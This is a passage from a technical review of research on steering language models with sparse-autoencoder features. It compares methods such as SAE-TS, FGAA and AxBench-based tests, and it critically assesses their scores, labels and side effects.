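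Even the coherence score is open to doubt. With SAE-TS, coherence rises from 0.64 to about 0.71 before it falls. Chalnev and colleagues traced the rise to the correction, $-Mb$. Steering with the correction alone raised coherence to 0.72 at a scale of 60, while random vectors left it flat and then lowered it. One explanation is that the correction suppresses features that respond to incoherent text. But at a scale of 100 the correction also put a proper noun into almost every completion, and the samples read like magazine copy about films and bands. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have given higher marks to texts with names in them. In that case, a side effect common to all SAE-TS vectors would have improved their scores.

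The setting was also narrow. Both models were base models, which continue text and aren't trained to follow instructions. The researchers steered only at layer 12 and chose the target features by hand. A second opening, "Surprisingly,", gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on opening with "I think". The researchers didn't compare steering with prompting, although the paper suggests that steering vectors may be more robust than prompts.

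*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the kind of comparison missing here. It tested 23 methods, including naive feature steering but not SAE-TS, on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma models. It plotted how strongly the target concept appeared against the average of eleven kinds of degradation. No activation-steering method produced more of the concept than a written prompt without doing more damage. Steering can also have far more side effects than two ratings could show. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three other models and found that steering one changed roughly 22 to 33 others.

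### Targeting several features at once

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, extended SAE-TS two months after the revised paper appeared. Their method, FGAA, replaces the single hand-picked feature with a weighted set. They write example sentences that show the desired behaviour and others that don't, such as "I love you" and "I don't care". They run both sets through the SAE, average the feature activations and subtract. Then they remove features that are active more than 1% of the time, along with those that respond most to the marker at the start of a text, and keep the few features with the largest positive differences. If $t$ is the resulting list of target strengths, the steering vector is

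$$v = \frac{Mt}{\|Mt\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

With only one feature in $t$, this is the SAE-TS formula.

On Gemma-2-2B, FGAA averaged 0.470 and came first on eight of the nine topics. On the 9B model, it averaged 0.398 and came first on four. Soo and colleagues also rescored the older methods and got results close to the originals. On the 2B model, naive steering averaged 0.140, CAA 0.220 and SAE-TS 0.365. On the 9B model, naive steering averaged 0.227, CAA 0.273 and SAE-TS 0.347.

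This partial replication shows that the 2024 scores hold up when another team generates new texts, a useful check given the bug in the first version. But Soo and colleagues reused the published effect approximators, the nine topics, the judge and the scoring, so any quirk in those would reappear. They say that collecting training data for an approximator takes a long time and that only the layer 12 approximators were public. The comparison also favours FGAA, because they chose how many features to keep by trying one to eight on the same nine topics.

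In their data, the best number of features for anger on the 9B model was one, and it was the feature SAE-TS already used, so the two steering vectors were identical. They still scored 0.236 and 0.212, presumably because the sampled texts differed, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The 2024 scores come from more completions, but a gap of 0.02, like the one on the Christian topic for the smaller model, is still too small to rank two methods.

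Soo and colleagues found that FGAA vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with SAE-TS vectors on the smaller model, where 1 means the same direction, and 0.20 with naive ones. They describe FGAA and SAE-TS as converging independently on similar solutions, but both formulas subtract the same correction at full length, which alone would give two vectors a similarity of 0.5 even if their targets had nothing in common. The comparison with decoder directions is more informative. The FGAA vector for London was almost at right angles to the decoder direction (0.05), which helps explain why steering along the decoder direction achieved so little.

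Steering also affected Gemma-2-2B's general abilities, as measured by accuracy on MMLU. With vectors for anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories, accuracy stayed close to normal at scales below 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150 for all four methods. SAE-TS had its best London score at 100, inside that range, so a good score for topic and coherence may come with a large loss of knowledge. Comparing the methods at equal scales can't settle which does the least harm, because it ignores the advantage of a method that hits its target at a lower scale.

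### Estimating effects without generating text

The main practical obstacle to SAE-TS is the cost of the approximator, which researchers have to fit again for every layer and model. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids generating text by estimating effects from the SAE's weights and from how often each feature is active in a dataset. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and has encoder weights $e_i$, adding a small vector $\alpha v$ changes that probability by approximately

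$$\Delta p_i \approx \alpha\beta\,p_i(1 - p_i)\,(e_i \cdot v)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Morise then builds a vector from a limited number of decoder directions, chosen to bring these probabilities as close as possible to those in texts of the desired kind. A separate limit excludes features that would move the model too far from general text.

This estimate is more careful than encoding the steering vector itself, the shortcut that misled researchers about the corrigibility vector, because it starts from how the features behave on real text and allows a feature to become less active. But it assumes that the probabilities stay roughly stable as the model generates text, and it leaves out what later layers do with the vector, so it could not predict that steering with the month feature produces years.

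The method still worked well when the task was to write a question about a debate topic that fit one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes or evidence. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, it beat a written instruction for five of the seven kinds, with Morise picking the best steering strength for each. The only other steering method tested also built its vectors from SAE features, but it was not SAE-TS, so it remains unclear how much accuracy the lower-compute estimate loses.

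## Later tests of whether features cause what their labels say

Naive feature steering did far worse than SAE-TS in the 2024 tests. SAE features may be poorly suited to changing what a model writes, or researchers may have chosen the wrong features, labelled them badly, or steered too strongly or too weakly. The 2024 tests covered only nine topics at one layer, which wasn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Several groups have since run larger tests.

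### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark, *AxBench*, to compare steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. They took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models had labelled the *Gemma Scope* features from the texts that activate them. They sampled 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steered model had to work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to that concept.

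A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether the concept was present ($c$), whether the answer related to the instruction ($i$), and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering scales on five instructions, then tested the best scale on five others. These are the average scores on the 9B model:

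| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means, similar to CAA | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at least four in five answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts, but that doesn't explain why naive steering also scored lower than difference in means at layer 20.

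The last row of the table is the most informative about labels. Wu and colleagues used 144 example texts per concept to find the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average detection score across both models from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering did not improve, which shows that choosing a feature that recognises a concept much better can fail to make the model produce that concept more effectively.

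Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE scores partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which they say lean toward individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The steering scale is an unlikely cause, since the researchers chose it separately for every concept.

AxBench is a good test of whether steering with a feature produces what its label says, and it varies the context. But it catches side effects only when they make an answer disfluent or irrelevant, and it doesn't penalise a feature that works at only one steering strength.

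No published work seems to test SAE-TS on AxBench or on any instruction-tuned model. Testing it on AxBench would require new effect approximators, because the public ones are for layer 12, which AxBench doesn't use. CAA allows a rough comparison with AxBench's difference-in-means results. SAE-TS scored about a third higher than CAA on the 9B base model. The same lead over difference in means would give it a score of about 0.43 at layer 20 on AxBench, less than half the score for prompting. This is only a guess, because the two scoring systems differ so much.

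In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, especially when the requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks. They were testing whether SAEs help to detect a concept in a model's activations, not whether steering with a feature can produce that concept. For steering, they cited AxBench.

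### Input features and output features

In May 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that SAEs did poorly on AxBench partly because their features were chosen without a principled method. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text given to a model, from output features, which mainly influence the text it generates.

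To tell them apart, they first use the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours most. The logit lens converts the direction straight into token scores, skipping the model's later layers. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They take the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compute

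$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without. It is close to 1 if amplification makes the model almost certain to write a listed token, and close to 0 if it makes no difference.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly after the opening "She saw a", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This is a real example of the effect that the imagined "Dear" feature illustrates.

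A feature at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Its decoder direction promotes "hair", and when steered at a suitable scale, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher scale the model wrote only "hair", so steering can fail at too high a scale even when the feature has a high output score.

Few features scored high on both measures. Even those that did tended to produce associated words. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses". Output scores were mostly near zero in the first half of the network, and high scores appeared in roughly the last third. Chalnev and colleagues steered at layer 12 of 26, where few features are likely to be good output features, so their choice of layer may explain some of naive steering's poor results.

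### How much did filtering help?

Arad and colleagues then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B on the AxBench concepts, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. This filter raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. They describe a nearly threefold improvement because they compare their filtered scores with those of Wu and colleagues rather than with their own unfiltered scores.

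Their scores were already well above the originals before filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the gap, and they did use a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer. This can raise the score. For example, if one fluent answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, both score 0 on AxBench, but averaging their ratings first gives the pair a score of 1.2. The paper's comparison of its filtered score of 0.546 with the published 0.630 for ReFT-r1 is therefore unreliable.

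Removing a feature also removes its concept from the test, which creates another problem. The surviving concepts may be easier for every method, but the scores for prompting and fine-tuning still come from the full set. The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 concepts at each layer survive. In a separate experiment on random features from all layers, a threshold ten times looser (0.01) removed about 60% of the features.

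The output score does pick out better features, though. In that separate experiment, removing equally large random groups of features brought no significant improvement. When another team applied the filter to its own SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the AxBench score rose from 0.142 to 0.255. The test takes about six seconds per feature, which makes it valuable for finding features that work. It is less useful for defending labels, because it doesn't use the label and only checks a feature against the tokens its own direction favours, on one prompt and at one scale.

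### Labels from tagged posts

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they used the share of a post's tokens on which it was active to predict the post's tags. They penalised false alarms heavily and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. Like Neuronpedia's labels, these still come from what activates a feature, but people wrote the tags. A feature also had to be active on at least 5% of a post's tokens to count, which may favour features for topics over features for single words.

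The researchers clamped the chosen features in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, choosing a strength for each feature on one set of instructions and testing it on another. With labels from several of the forums, the AxBench scores came close to the published LoRA scores of about 0.6 but remained below those for prompting. The researchers had tuned the method on seven forums at layer 32, so they used layer 17 and four other forums to check whether it generalised.

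Feature steering probably scored higher with tags partly because the tags are easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them. But on the concept rating alone, feature steering nearly matched prompting when the labels came from tags, and it lagged behind with Neuronpedia's labels. Easier concepts would help both methods, so they wouldn't by themselves close that gap.

A hundred random features that kept their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, which suggests that the new evaluation didn't cause the higher scores. The features selected by Jørgensen and Hansen's method steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of feature matters as well as the wording of its label.

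They say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept. A finer search over strengths may have raised the new scores a little, but it can't be the main reason they are higher.

Jørgensen and Hansen's method also included a filter on the output score, with a loose threshold of 0.001, and removing it made only a modest difference. This is consistent with the earlier paper by Arad and colleagues, which reported a stronger effect with a threshold 100 times higher. At 0.001, Arad and colleagues had also found small gains, from 0.293 to 0.373 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.415 at layer 31.

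This is the best evidence so far that carefully made labels drawn from activations can predict what steering produces, but it covers only popular topics in one model. The same method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with that model's SAEs, and nobody knows whether the cause was the model, its SAEs or the settings.

The sample answers also show problems that the score misses. With an "alcohol" feature clamped high, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" but then warned about excessive drinking. With a "formula-1" feature, it answered a request for the third verse of a Rick Astley song with invented lines about pole position, and the judge gave this answer 1 out of 2 for following the instruction. With a "China" feature, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and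 think it is more useful for research than for products.

### Do clearer features steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering, as one might expect if good labels help. They trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict from the description which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score on 100 concepts per SAE.

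The rankings of the SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall rank coefficient of 0.298. This coefficient is 1 if every pair of SAEs comes in the same order on both measures and 0 if as many pairs agree in order as disagree, so 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The coefficient was highest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and was close to zero or negative among those with several hundred. These group figures are uncertain because each group had only 15 SAEs.

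Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, slightly above the 0.255 they got with the output score. Part of the advantage over the output score may come from trying several groups of features and keeping the one that steered best. The new measure doesn't depend on which token the model becomes confident about, so it finds features with strong effects, whether or not those effects match their labels.

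After this selection, the rank coefficient fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study shows that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well it will steer. The paper also concludes that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. This goes too far, because the researchers compared the steering scores of a few selected features with an interpretability score for the whole SAE. A fairer test would score the interpretability of the selected features themselves.

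Choosing features one at a time may also be part of why steering falls short. SAEs often split a concept among several similar features, and a ranking can put some of them near the top and others far down. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two base models with 100 features at once. When they replaced half of the top 100 with features picked at random from just outside or below that half, some of the mixed sets worked better than the original. Adding features similar to the top ones usually improved success rates by only a point or two, so splitting probably isn't the main reason.

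### Other scales and several features at once

These comparisons all try a range of steering scales but report only the best result. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Michael Riegler and Birk Torpmann-Hagen examine the whole range. Steering Qwen3-1.7B with their AI-disclaimer feature produced philosophical musing instead of disclaimers, but most of the text was repetitive, so a general breakdown in the model's output could explain the change.

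A similar feature in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B gives stronger evidence. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to three open-ended questions contained a disclaimer, and 5.6% used a collective "we" voice. Steering against the feature at a scale of −200 lowered the disclaimer rate to 61.1%, as expected from its label. It also made every answer use the "we" voice, which was not expected from the label. The vocabulary was almost as varied as without steering, so the text hadn't broken down. The feature partly has the effect its label describes, but it also has another effect, which differs with the scale.

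It isn't clear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch. One feature, labelled as humans creating art, had an almost continuous effect. The share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at a scale of −1,000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at 500. But for most features, any scale large enough to change the style had already degraded the text, so the screen could hardly have found many switches. The usual automatic checks, which look for loops and very short outputs, missed much of this damage. They flagged no degenerate text in some settings where the variety of vocabulary had fallen to about a third of normal.

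The grids also suggest that testing features one at a time can miss side effects. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimer and wonder, at a scale of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three produced the placeholder text described earlier in 7 of 72 outputs. A soup recipe kept its headings but listed meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" as ingredients.

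The researchers then suppressed five other sets of three features, all active on ordinary prompts, with the same total force. None of the 360 outputs contained placeholders, so suppressing the original three features causes an unusual kind of damage. But it does not cause an unusual amount, since between 8.3% and 54.2% of the other sets' outputs were degenerate by the usual checks, compared with 4.2% for the original set.

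It is also uncertain whether the damage depends on suppressing the features together. Suppressing three features at 500 pushes the model about as hard as suppressing one at 1,000, so some of the apparent combined effect may come from the stronger push. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at 1,000 produced placeholders in 1 of 90 outputs, and with counts this small, the true rate could be close to the rate for all three together. Either way, a side-effect test that suppressed each feature separately at 500 would have passed all three, and their labels gave no reason to check the soup recipe.
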